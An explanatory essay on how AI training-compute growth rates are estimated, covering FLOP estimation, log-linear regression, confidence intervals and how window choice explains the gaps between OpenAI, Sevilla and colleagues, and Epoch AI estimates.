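# How the choice of years and the number of data points change estimates of AI compute growth

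## How a growth rate is estimated from a list of training runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model, in which a developer feeds the model examples and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Typical well-known models of 2010 took around $10^{15}$ FLOP to train, and the largest model of 2025 with a public estimate took about $5 \times 10^{26}$. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so forecasters want to know how fast training compute grows. To estimate the rate, they list AI systems, estimate the training compute of each, plot the estimates against release dates and fit a line.

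Three analyses published within four years reached very different results. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In response, Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) reported that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues summarised Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months for 2010 to 2022, a period that includes nearly all the years the other two analyses covered.

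Over three years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 1,500, a doubling time of 5.6 months multiplies it by 86, and a two-year doubling time multiplies it by less than three. Most of the disagreement between published estimates comes from which years and systems each analyst chose and how they treated a few very large training runs. Following the calculation from a single training run to the published rate shows why these choices can matter so much.

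### Estimating the compute of one training run

Papers often leave out a model's training compute, so analysts estimate it from the details the papers do give. OpenAI used two methods, and Sevilla and colleagues adopted both.

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations. An analyst can use a network's architecture to work out how many operations the network needs to process one training example, a step called the forward pass. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, and the two passes together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. The analyst multiplies that total by the number of examples and by the number of times the training run went through them.

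OpenAI worked this through for AlexNet, the image classifier from the University of Toronto whose appearance in 2012 many people treat as the start of modern deep learning. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each of which counts as two operations, and its training run went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

$$0.75 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

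OpenAI gives a slightly lower total, $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, presumably because it rounded the factors for publication. It converts this to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for one day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their theoretical top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the training run achieves. It doesn't use the model's architecture. The AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two GTX 580 graphics chips (GPUs), each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%, based on its experience with GPUs, so the calculation is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33. With OpenAI's rounding, this comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, within 8% of the estimate from counting operations.

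The two calculations agree so closely for AlexNet partly by luck, but they are also fairly close for the four other systems for which OpenAI publishes both. The largest gap is for a Google project that searched automatically for good network designs, where the results are 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and for most of the systems it also checked with the original authors.

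Some entries are based on much weaker evidence. For Google's translation system of 2016, OpenAI knew the chips and training time only for a research version. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, so OpenAI multiplied the result by about 32. Nearly all of the final figure, 79 petaflop/s-days, therefore comes from a guess about scale. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute that has continued the 2022 dataset, still lists almost the same value for the system. Utilisation is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, mentions that the team often assumed 10%, where OpenAI had assumed 33%. The team sometimes also had to guess the type of GPU from the year of publication.

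Estimates of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind released in 2017, differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI estimated 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, or roughly $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while Epoch AI now lists $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. They may differ on what counts as training, since most of the compute went into simulated games that generated the training data.

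All these figures cover only the final training run. Developers usually train a model several times with different settings before choosing one, and papers seldom report how much compute those trials used. The total compute a laboratory uses to develop a model is therefore larger than the compute for the final run, by an amount that outsiders mostly cannot estimate.

### Fitting the line

Estimates that run from $10^{15}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP do not fit on an ordinary graph: the largest few would tower over a flat line of everything else. Analysts take the logarithm instead. On a logarithmic scale, growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line, and the model is

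$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t + \text{error}$$

where $C$ is a system's training compute, $t$ is its release date in years, $a$ sets the height of the line and $b$ is its slope. The slope is the growth rate, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year, or OOM per year. Fitting this equation to a list of systems is a log-linear regression.

No straight line passes through every point, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. A point's residual is its vertical distance from the line. A system with a residual of 1 used ten times as much compute as the line gives for its date, and one with a residual of –1 used a tenth as much. The standard rule, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Because the residuals are squared, a system 2 OOM from the line adds four times as much to the sum as a system 1 OOM away. A few systems far from the line can therefore influence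 the fit more than many systems close to it.

Residuals in this field are large. In Epoch AI's table, BERT-Large, a Google language model from October 2018, took $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, while StyleGAN, an image generator that the chip company NVIDIA released two months later, took $3.9 \times 10^{16}$. The two are almost 4 OOM apart, and a factor-of-two error in either estimate would shift it by only 0.3 OOM. So the scatter around the line comes mainly from real differences between projects, and much less from estimation errors. Across the 428 systems in that fit, release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

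Because the line is fitted to the logarithm of compute, assuming a utilisation three times too high for every system moves each point and the line up by 0.48 OOM without changing the slope. Errors in the estimates distort the growth rate only if they differ systematically between early and late systems.

### Converting between units

Authors report the slope as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, as a yearly growth factor, or as a doubling time. A slope of $b$ OOM per year means that compute multiplies by $10^b$ every year and doubles every $12 \log_{10} 2 / b \approx 3.61/b$ months.

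| Slope (OOM per year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5× | 9.0 | 100× |
| 0.6 | 4.0× | 6.0 | 1,000× |
| 0.7 | 5.0× | 5.2 | 3,200× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 3.6 | 100,000× |

Slopes rounded to one decimal place can mislead. Sevilla and colleagues report 0.7 OOM per year alongside a doubling time of 5.6 months, but that doubling time corresponds to 0.65 OOM per year, or a factor of 4.4 per year. Epoch AI also reports 0.7 OOM per year as the current rate for frontier language models, but its figure corresponds to a factor of 5 per year. After five years, growing by a factor of 5 per year leads to nearly twice as much compute as growing by a factor of 4.4. Doubling times or yearly factors are safer for comparing studies.

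The conversion can also be used to check OpenAI's result. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero came out just under 61 months apart, which gives one doubling every 3.3 months, very close to the published 3.4. This calculation uses only two systems on the list, so its closeness to OpenAI's figure is an early sign that a long trend can depend heavily on its first and last points.

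### Intervals and the bootstrap

A different list of systems from the same years would have produced a somewhat different slope, and a confidence interval shows how much the slope could vary from list to list. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% intervals calculated from repeated samples would contain the true slope 95% of the time.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated their interval with a bootstrap, which uses the list as a stand-in for the wider population of systems. A computer draws 98 systems at random from the list of 98, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. It fits a line to this resample, records the slope and starts again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, the computer also multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2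 in each round.

The resulting interval for 2010 to 2022 was a doubling time of 5.0 to 6.2 months. This equals growth by a factor of 5.3 down to 3.8 per year, since a longer doubling time means slower growth. An interval can also be calculated with a formula that uses the slope's standard error, which measures how much the slope would typically vary from sample to sample. Epoch AI used the standard error for its 428 systems. Its later work mostly gives 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than 95% intervals from the same data, so an Epoch AI interval that is narrower than the one from 2022 isn't necessarily more precise.

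### The datasets and the current rate

OpenAI's list for 2012 to 2018 had 15 systems. They were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had left enough information for an estimate. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems going back to 1952. For 2010 to 2022 they had 98, after dropping a few with unusually low compute. They called these systems milestone models and chose them mainly for citations, advances on benchmarks, historical importance or notable use. Epoch AI now calls them notable models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) used 333 estimates for notable models released from 2010 to May 2024 and gave a growth factor of 4.1 per year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

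Epoch AI's later fit, to 428 notable models up to September 2025, gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The text above the table still gives an older figure of 4.4, which people also quote. Epoch AI's whole database has more than 3,200 systems, but a fit like this one leaves out most of them because they are not notable or lack a date or a compute estimate.

Epoch AI's current headline rate covers a narrower group, frontier language models. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that their training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI defines frontier models as the largest by training compute at the time of release, and this trend uses the top five. The total increase since 2020 is about 10,000×.

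This figure is a less certain guide to growth in 2026. The update date applies to the whole dashboard, which also covers chips, data centres and model capabilities, and Epoch AI had already found growth of 5.0× a year for top language models between mid-2020 and May 2024. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The 5× is best read as an average since 2020, and it could easily fail to reflect a change of pace in the past year.

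Newer growth rates exist for related quantities and are easy to confuse with this one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5× a year. That rate is for the combined computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, whatever their buyers use them for. The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales for some years, because a developer can give a single run a larger share of its chips or train for longer.

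## Why few data points and short windows give wide intervals

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 and got an interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months for the doubling time. When they fitted only the 79 systems from 2016 onwards, the interval widened to 4.9 to 10.0 months. Losing half of the years widened the interval much more than losing a fifth of the systems, as the formula for the uncertainty of a slope shows.

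### The standard error of the slope

The simplest case is a line through two systems released $T$ years apart. Its slope is the difference between their heights on the logarithmic scale, divided by $T$. If a typical system lies 1 OOM above or below the true trend, that difference is typically wrong by about 1.4 OOM, whatever $T$ is. For systems released one year apart, the slope is then wrong by about 1.4 OOM per year, more than twice the true slope if that is around 0.6. The error falls to about 0.14 OOM per year when the systems are ten years apart.

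With more systems, least squares gives the slope as

$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)\, y_i}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the logarithm of a system's compute, $t_i$ is its date and $\bar t$ is the average date. The slope is therefore a weighted sum of the heights, in which a system counts for more the further its date lies from the average.

Now suppose that each height equals the true trend plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the slope is the same weighted sum, applied to the random errors instead of the heights. Variances of independent errors add up once each weight is squared, so the variance of the slope is

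$$\frac{\sigma^2 \sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}{\left(\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

Nobody knows $\sigma$, so analysts replace it with an estimate $s$ from the residuals: add up the squared residuals, divide by $n - 2$ and take the square root. They divide by $n - 2$ and not by $n$ because least squares chose the line's height and slope to make the residuals small, so the fitted line runs closer to the points than the true trend does. The standard error of the slope is then

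$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

For $n$ dates spaced evenly over $T$ years, the average squared distance from the middle date is about $T^2/12$. The sum is then about $nT^2/12$, and

$$SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\, s}{T\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{3.46\, s}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

This version is slightly too high for short lists (by 12% for nine dates), but it is good enough for a quick check.

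The number of systems appears under a square root and the length of the window doesn't. Doubling the window therefore narrows the interval as much as collecting four times as many systems from the same years. In practice a longer window also contains more systems. If developers release $m$ suitable systems a year, then $n = mT$ and

$$SE \approx \frac{3.46\, s}{\sqrt{m}\; T^{1.5}}$$

Halving the window makes the interval $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, times wider. Cutting it to a quarter makes the interval eight times wider.

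The results of Sevilla and colleagues fit this reasonably well. Going from 98 systems over twelve years to 79 over six should make the slope's interval about 2.2 times as wide, if the dates are evenly spaced and the scatter stays the same. Their interval became 2.7 times as wide, after converting doubling times back to slopes. Two of their other fits use 19 systems each. The fit for a mixture of smaller fields, such as speech and robotics, covers 2009 to 2022 and gives a doubling time of 5.8 to 8.2 months. The fit for unusually large models covers 2016 to 2022 and gives 7.9 to 25.6 months.

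Trends for single companies show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.9× a year for Google DeepMind's largest models between July 2012 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.8× to 6.1×. For OpenAI, whose data start only in August 2017, the estimate was 5.3×, with an interval of 2.5× to 10.2×. OpenAI's interval is three times as wide on the logarithmic scale.

The interval's width also depends on the scatter $s$. Epoch AI's fit to frontier models from 2010 to May 2024 uses fewer models than its fit to all notable models from the same years, but its interval is narrower (4.9× to 5.7×, compared with 3.7× to 4.6×) because frontier models lie about half as far from their line. Their scatter is smaller partly because the frontier group, by definition, includes only the largest models.

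### Why small samples need a larger multiplier

An analyst turns a standard error into an interval by multiplying it by a number that depends on the confidence level. For a 90% interval from many data points, that number is 1.645, which comes from the normal distribution.

A short list needs a larger one because $s$ is itself uncertain. A handful of points can lie close to a line by luck, and the formula then gives a standard error that is far too small. With five points, $s$ comes out at less than half of the true scatter about one time in seven. With nine points, this happens about 3% of the time. Student's t-distribution allows for the extra uncertainty, and its quantiles replace 1.645:

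| Number of points | Multiplier for a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.31 |
| 4 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 2.35 |
| 9 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 1.73 |
| Very many | 1.645 |

Beyond about 20 points the correction hardly matters. Below six it is large.

A bootstrap has no such multiplier, and it gives erratic results on very short lists. Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone and got growth of 10.9× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. About one in ten bootstrap resamples from a list of five contains only two different models. The fitted line then runs through just two points, and it can be extremely steep if their dates are close together. Epoch AI called the trend "incredibly noisy" and preferred its estimate from a longer list of OpenAI models.

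### A worked example with nine records

Lists of training runs are too long to work through by hand, but Epoch AI has published a much shorter list for a related quantity, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The analysis appeared in June 2026, according to the listing in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its text mentions ten past records, but its table has nine:

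| Date | Data centre | H100-equivalents | Years since first record | Log₁₀ of capacity | Residual (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 0.00 | 4.90 | −0.07 |
| 2 Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 0.06 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 0.52 | 5.30 | 0.06 |
| 23 Jun 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 0.87 | 5.48 | 0.06 |
| 14 Oct 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.17 | 5.57 | −0.01 |
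| 23 Dec 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.37 | 5.67 | 0.00 |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 1.55 | 5.69 | −0.08 |
| 23 Mar 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.61 | 5.84 | 0.04 |
| 28 May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.79 | 5.88 | −0.01 |

The average date is 0.993 years after the first record, in early August 2025. The squared distances from it add up to 3.60, and the sum on top of the slope formula is 1.853. The slope is therefore

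$$b = \frac{1.853}{3.60} = 0.515 \text{ OOM per year}$$

This is growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling time of 7.0 months, and both figures match Epoch AI's. The squared residuals add up to 0.0198, so

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.0198}{9 - 2}} = 0.053 \qquad SE = \frac{0.053}{\sqrt{3.60}} = 0.028$$

The multiplier for nine points is 1.895, so the 90% interval for the slope is $0.515 \pm 1.895 \times 0.028$, or 0.46 to 0.57 OOM per year. Dividing 3.61 by each end of the interval gives doubling times of 7.8 and 6.4 months.

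The same steps for the first five and the last five records give:

| | All nine | First five | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered (months) | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Slope (OOM per year) | 0.515 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| Scatter $s$ (OOM) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| $\sum (t - \bar t)^2$ | 3.60 | 1.03 | 0.225 |
| Standard error | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.101 |
| Multiplier | 1.895 | 2.353 | 2.353 |
| Doubling time (months) | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
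| 90% interval (months) | 6.4–7.8 | 5.2–8.3 | 4.8–13.1 |

The last five records give almost exactly the same slope as all nine, but the slope's interval is 4.5 times as wide. Nearly all of the difference comes from the dates, which are so close together that they alone would make the interval four times as wide. The larger multiplier for five points widens it by another 24%. The last five lie slightly closer to their line, which narrows it a little. The first five records cover almost twice as much time as the last five, and their slope's interval is about half as wide.

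Such differences matter when someone extends the line. By early November 2026, Epoch AI listed 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The line through all nine records gives 1.3 million for that date. A line through only the last five gives a similar central forecast, but uncertainty about its slope alone gives a range of 0.9 to 1.9 million.

Even the interval from all nine records is probably too narrow. The formula estimates the errors from the scatter around the line, which here is only about 13%. Epoch AI expects one in five of its capacity estimates for record-holders to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.3, and it is unsure of their opening dates by several months. Successive records also aren't independent, since each must exceed the one before. When Epoch AI randomly altered the capacities and dates 1,000 times, picking out the record-holders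 again and refitting the line each time, the middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, or doubling times of 10.0 to 5.1 months. Epoch AI offers this range only as an illustration, but it is a safer guide than 6.4 to 7.8 months.

### Fourteen years of notable models against two

Epoch AI's 2024 article estimates growth in training compute over a long window and a short one. The estimate for 2010 to May 2024 is 4.1× a year (3.7× to 4.6×). For notable models released since February 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues published their paper, the estimate is 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

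The formula for evenly spaced dates comes close to the first interval. Epoch AI reports an average squared prediction error of 3.27 for this fit. If the unit is squared orders of magnitude, as the width of the interval suggests, a typical model lies about 1.8 OOM from the line. For 333 models over 14.4 years,

$$SE \approx \frac{3.46 \times 1.8}{14.4 \times \sqrt{333}} \approx 0.024 \text{ OOM per year}$$

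This gives a 90% interval of 3.8× to 4.5×. The reported interval is a little wider because the formula is for evenly spaced dates, whereas most of the models are recent and so closer together in time.

The short window covers 2.3 years. If the number of models a year were constant, its interval would be about 16 times as wide as the long window's on the logarithmic scale, but the reported interval is only about nine times as wide. The growing number of notable models can explain the difference. At a constant number a year, 53 of the 333 models would fall in the short window, but the formula gives the reported interval if about 100 do.

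Even with those extra models, the short window leaves the growth rate very uncertain. An interval of 1.5× to 11.8× a year corresponds to doubling times from 20 months down to 3.4, which covers most of the range between OpenAI's estimate and Lyzhov's. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 8 at the low end and 230,000 at the high end.

Epoch AI concluded that both results were consistent with the earlier estimate and suggested that the trend had held. The results are consistent with that estimate, but the recent models add little support for the claim that the trend held, because their interval is also consistent with growth having slowed to 2× a year or risen to 10×. The two central estimates are similar partly by luck, since a slightly different list of recent models could easily have produced a very different second estimate.

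The formula also shows how many years of data a precise estimate would need. Suppose the scatter stays at 1.8 OOM and about 43 notable models with compute estimates come out each year, as the figure of 100 implies. If growth is 4.4× a year, one year of data would give a 90% interval from an eightfold fall to a 160-fold rise. Narrowing the interval to between 3.5× and 5.5× would take about six years of data. A slope fitted to the past year alone therefore can't support a claim that growth in the compute of notable models sped up or slowed down within that year.

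The problem also affects series with much less scatter, such as sales of AI chips. In some of the data since 2024, growth in the computing power sold each quarter appears to be slowing, but Epoch AI found the evidence statistically insignificant and noted that the apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between two generations of chips. With only about ten quarters of data, a real slowdown could easily be too small to detect, so the result doesn't establish that growth has been steady.

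### Why intervals for doubling times are lopsided

An interval calculated from the standard error is symmetric around the slope. For the last five data-centre records, it extends 0.24 OOM per year in each direction. The corresponding doubling time is 7.1 months, and its interval extends 2.3 months below that and 6.0 months above.

The intervals are lopsided because the doubling time is calculated by dividing by the slope. Raising a slope from 0.5 to 0.7 OOM per year shortens the doubling time by about two months, from 7.2 to 5.2. Lowering it by the same amount, to 0.3, lengthens the doubling time by almost five months, to 12. The closer the slope gets to zero, the faster the doubling time grows. The effect is barely visible in precise estimates, such as 5.6 months with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2. It is severe in the fit by Sevilla and colleagues to 19 unusually large models, where the estimate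 is 10.7 months and the interval extends 2.8 months below it and 14.9 months above.

A long upper end on a doubling-time interval means that the data cannot rule out a low slope, but they cannot rule out a high one either, so it is not evidence that growth is slowing. The interval looks more symmetric in OOM per year, which makes that the better unit for comparing widths.

If the slope's interval includes zero, converting its two ends to doubling times no longer gives a valid interval. At a slope of zero, compute never doubles, so the doubling time is infinite. A slope just below zero gives a very large negative doubling time, whose size is the time in which compute would halve. Dropping one more data-centre record makes the interval include zero. The last four records cover five months and give a slope of 0.53 OOM per year, close to all the earlier results, but with a 90% interval of −0.03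 to 1.09. Dividing 3.61 by each end gives −136 months and 3.3 months. The range between those values includes a doubling time of one month, which is inconsistent with the data, and excludes one of ten months, which fits them well. The slope's interval actually means that capacity doubled every 3.3 months or more slowly, and possibly didn't grow at all.

Sevilla and colleagues had this problem with 13 game-playing systems from 2009 to 2022. They report a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a 95% interval of −4.1 to 35.5 months. Their interval for the slope is 0.0 to 1.1 OOM per year, so compute must have fallen in a few of the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. The lower end of the doubling-time interval is negative because sorting by doubling time puts those few resamples below the fastest growth, when they belong beyond the slowest. The slope's interval corresponds to doubling times of about 3.3 months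 or longer, with no upper limit. The team could not find a consistent trend in games, and suggested that the data might be too sparse or that different games might really be separate fields.

### Intervals with different confidence levels

Interval widths are only comparable when the intervals have the same confidence level, and sources on compute growth use at least three different levels. With many data points, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the estimated slope, a 90% interval 1.645 and a 95% interval 1.96. A 95% interval is therefore about one and a half times as wide as an 80% interval from the same data.

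For short lists and doubling times, the choice matters even more. The last five data-centre records give these intervals:

| Confidence level | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5.3–10.4 |
| 90% | 4.8–13.1 |
| 95% | 4.3–18.8 |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows might think that they came from different data.

Readers can't always rely on the stated level of an interval either, because the labels in Epoch AI's 2024 article are inconsistent. For the largest language models since mid-2020, the main text gives growth of 5.0× a year with a 90% interval of 3.1× to 7.3×, but the summary table labels the same interval 80%. The interval for Meta AI's largest models and the range of dates for a slowdown around 2018 also have both labels. An appendix describes its intervals as 80%, but the columns in the tables below that description are labelled 90%.

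The article alone isn't enough to tell which label is right. If 3.1× to 7.3× is an 80% interval, the 90% interval would be roughly 2.7× to 8.2×. That would weaken any claim that growth was faster than 3× a year, but it would not change the central estimate.

Converting between slopes and doubling times can also expose misprints. For nine record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues print a median doubling time of 7.6 months, which is above the 7.1 months they print as the upper end of its interval. The slope's interval in the same row is 0.3 to 0.6 OOM per year. A slope of 0.3 corresponds to the longest doubling time, so the upper end should be around 12 months.

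## How the first and last year chosen change the growth rate

OpenAI estimated that AI compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for September 2012 to February 2022. When they fitted only the part of their data that covers OpenAI's period, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months, so the choice of years can account for most of the gap.

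### Fitting the same data over OpenAI's years

Sevilla and colleagues included more systems than OpenAI, extended the data four years further, and treated a group of unusually large models as a separate trend. They called these large-scale models and the rest regular-scale models. To find out which difference mattered, they split their data at AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and fitted each part separately. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals and the number of models. The large-scale models begin only in September 2015.

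| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 – Dec 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2), n = 31 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8), n = 24 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), n = 7 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1), n = 62 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0), n = 47 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6), n = 15 |
| Whole period | 5.7 (4.9–6.8), n = 93 | 5.7 (5.0–6.8), n = 72 | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), n = 19 |

Using 31 systems instead of OpenAI's 15 changes the doubling time only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 months, over roughly the same years. Adding the four later years raises it to 5.7 months.

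The team writes that either the longer period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain the disagreement with OpenAI. The table supports this only for the longer period. Separating the large-scale models without adding years raises the doubling time only from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes about half of the gap measured in OOM per year. The interval around 4.5 months includes 5.7, but so does the interval around 3.7, so by that standard the estimates didn't disagree in the first place.

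Two dates in the paper are wrong. The paper's text gives December 2018 for AlphaZero, but its table gives December 2017. The table must be right, because DeepMind first released the AlphaZero paper in December 2017. The fitted line for that period also supports the earlier date, since it rises by about 5 orders of magnitude, which takes 5.1 years at a doubling time of 3.7 months. The second error is in the table's row for all large-scale models. The row starts with AlphaGo Fan, an early version of DeepMind's Go program, which is dated December 2017 there but September 2015 higher up in the table. The earlier date fits the row's 19 models. Some counts are also inconsistent, because 7 and 15 large-scale models make 22, but the whole period has 19. None of these errors changes the results for all models.

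### Why the whole period is slower than both parts

The estimated doubling time is 5.7 months for the whole period, longer than the 3.7 and 4.5 months estimated for its two parts. This is because a single line through the whole period also has to fit the difference in compute between the earlier and later models.

The slope formula shows how much this difference counts. For each part, let $b_1$ or $b_2$ be the slope within the part, and $S_1$ or $S_2$ the sum of squared distances of its dates from its own average date. Let $b_m$ be the slope of the straight line that joins the average point of the earlier models to the average point of the later ones. A model's distance from the overall average date is its distance from its own part's average plus the distance of that average from the overall one. When these sums go into the slope formula, the cross terms cancel, because distances from an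 average add up to zero. What remains is a weighted average of three slopes:

$$b = \frac{S_1 b_1 + S_2 b_2 + B\, b_m}{S_1 + S_2 + B} \qquad B = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,(\bar t_2 - \bar t_1)^2$$

The two parts last 5.2 and 4.2 years, so with evenly spread dates their average dates are 4.7 years apart. That gives $S_1 \approx 31 \times 5.2^2/12 \approx 70$, $S_2 \approx 62 \times 4.2^2/12 \approx 91$ and $B \approx 20.7 \times 4.7^2 \approx 457$. The published doubling times supply every slope except $b_m$, which the formula then determines:

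| | Slope (OOM per year) | Doubling time (months) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Sep 2012 – Dec 2017 | 0.98 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Within Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 15% |
| Between the two average points | 0.55 | 6.6 | 74% |
| Whole period | 0.63 | 5.7 | 100% |

The slope between the two parts' average points has almost three quarters of the total weight. This is normal, because its share is exactly three quarters when the two parts have the same length and the same number of evenly spread models.

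That slope is low because the line fitted to the later models starts well below the end of the line fitted to the earlier ones. The earlier line ends at about $10^{21}$ FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts at about $5 \times 10^{19}$, about a twentieth as much. DeepMind's very large Go programs of 2017 help to raise the end of the earlier line, and many of the models that followed were ordinary in size. Each line therefore shows fast growth, but the drop between them cancels some of it.

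The size of the drop depends on where the analyst splits the data. Sevilla and colleagues also split theirs around 2016, which gives doubling times of 5.3 months before the split and 6.7 months after it, compared with 5.6 months for the whole of 2010 to 2022. With this split, the later trend line starts about three times higher than the earlier one ends, and the same calculation gives a slope of about 0.69 orders of magnitude per year between the average points.

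The estimate of recent growth, as of early 2022, also depends heavily on which of the two cuts an analyst reports. A window that starts around 2016 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, or 3.5× a year, while one that starts in December 2017 gives 4.5 months, or 6.3× a year. The large models of 2016 and 2017 fall near the start of the longer window and flatten its trend line. The 95% intervals for the doubling times (4.9 to 10.0 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months) overlap, so the data don't show that growth differed between the two windows.

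### One slowing trend or two separate trends

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of their table. In the first, all models follow a single trend, with compute doubling about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months afterwards. This would explain OpenAI's faster rate, because its data stopped before the slowdown. In the second, large-scale models began a separate trend in late 2015 with far more compute, while compute for regular-scale models kept doubling at much the same pace (every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it). OpenAI's line would then be too steep because it ran from regular-scale models in the early years to large-scale models at the end.

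The team's first reason for preferring the two-trend reading is that it seems to predict developments after 2017 better, whereas Lyzhov had found that a single trend did not continue past 2017. This is a good argument against a single trend with a constant rate, but a weaker one against a single trend that slowed, because OpenAI's rate would also have stopped holding if growth had slowed. The team had also seen the models of 2018 to 2022 before it proposed the two trends, so the trends' fit to those years isn't a real prediction.

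The paper's other reason is that companies started to spend far more on a few projects than earlier trends would have suggested. It cites rough cost estimates of \$35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, \$12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, in 2019, and \$4.6 million for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates support a sudden jump in spending, and falling costs after the jump would help explain why the compute of large-scale models grew slowly. But three rough estimates aren't enough to tell whether the projects formed a separate category or were just early examples of spending that would later become normal. The team acknowledges that this is hard to judge without inside knowledge, and that it isn't confident in the distinction between the two groups.

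Separating out the large-scale models removes only some of the mismatch between the whole period and its parts, which is a further difficulty for the two-trend reading. Without those models, the table still gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for the whole period, longer than the 4.5 and 4.2 months for its two parts. The regular-scale trend line for the earlier part ends at about $10^{20}$ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later part starts at $2 \times 10^{19}$, a fivefold drop. If regular-scale models had followed one steady trend, the two lines should roughly meet. The drop could easily be noise, since the earlier part has only 24 models and the intervals for both parts include 5.7 months.

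If growth continued at the same rate, the compute of the largest models would double every nine or ten months under the two-trend reading and about every four and a half months under the single-trend reading. Epoch AI has since estimated a doubling time of 5.2 months for the five largest language models since 2020, which is much closer to the single-trend figure. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate covers only language models and includes two years that were already in the 2022 data. The slow growth of large-scale models now looks like noise, which the team had warned was possible.

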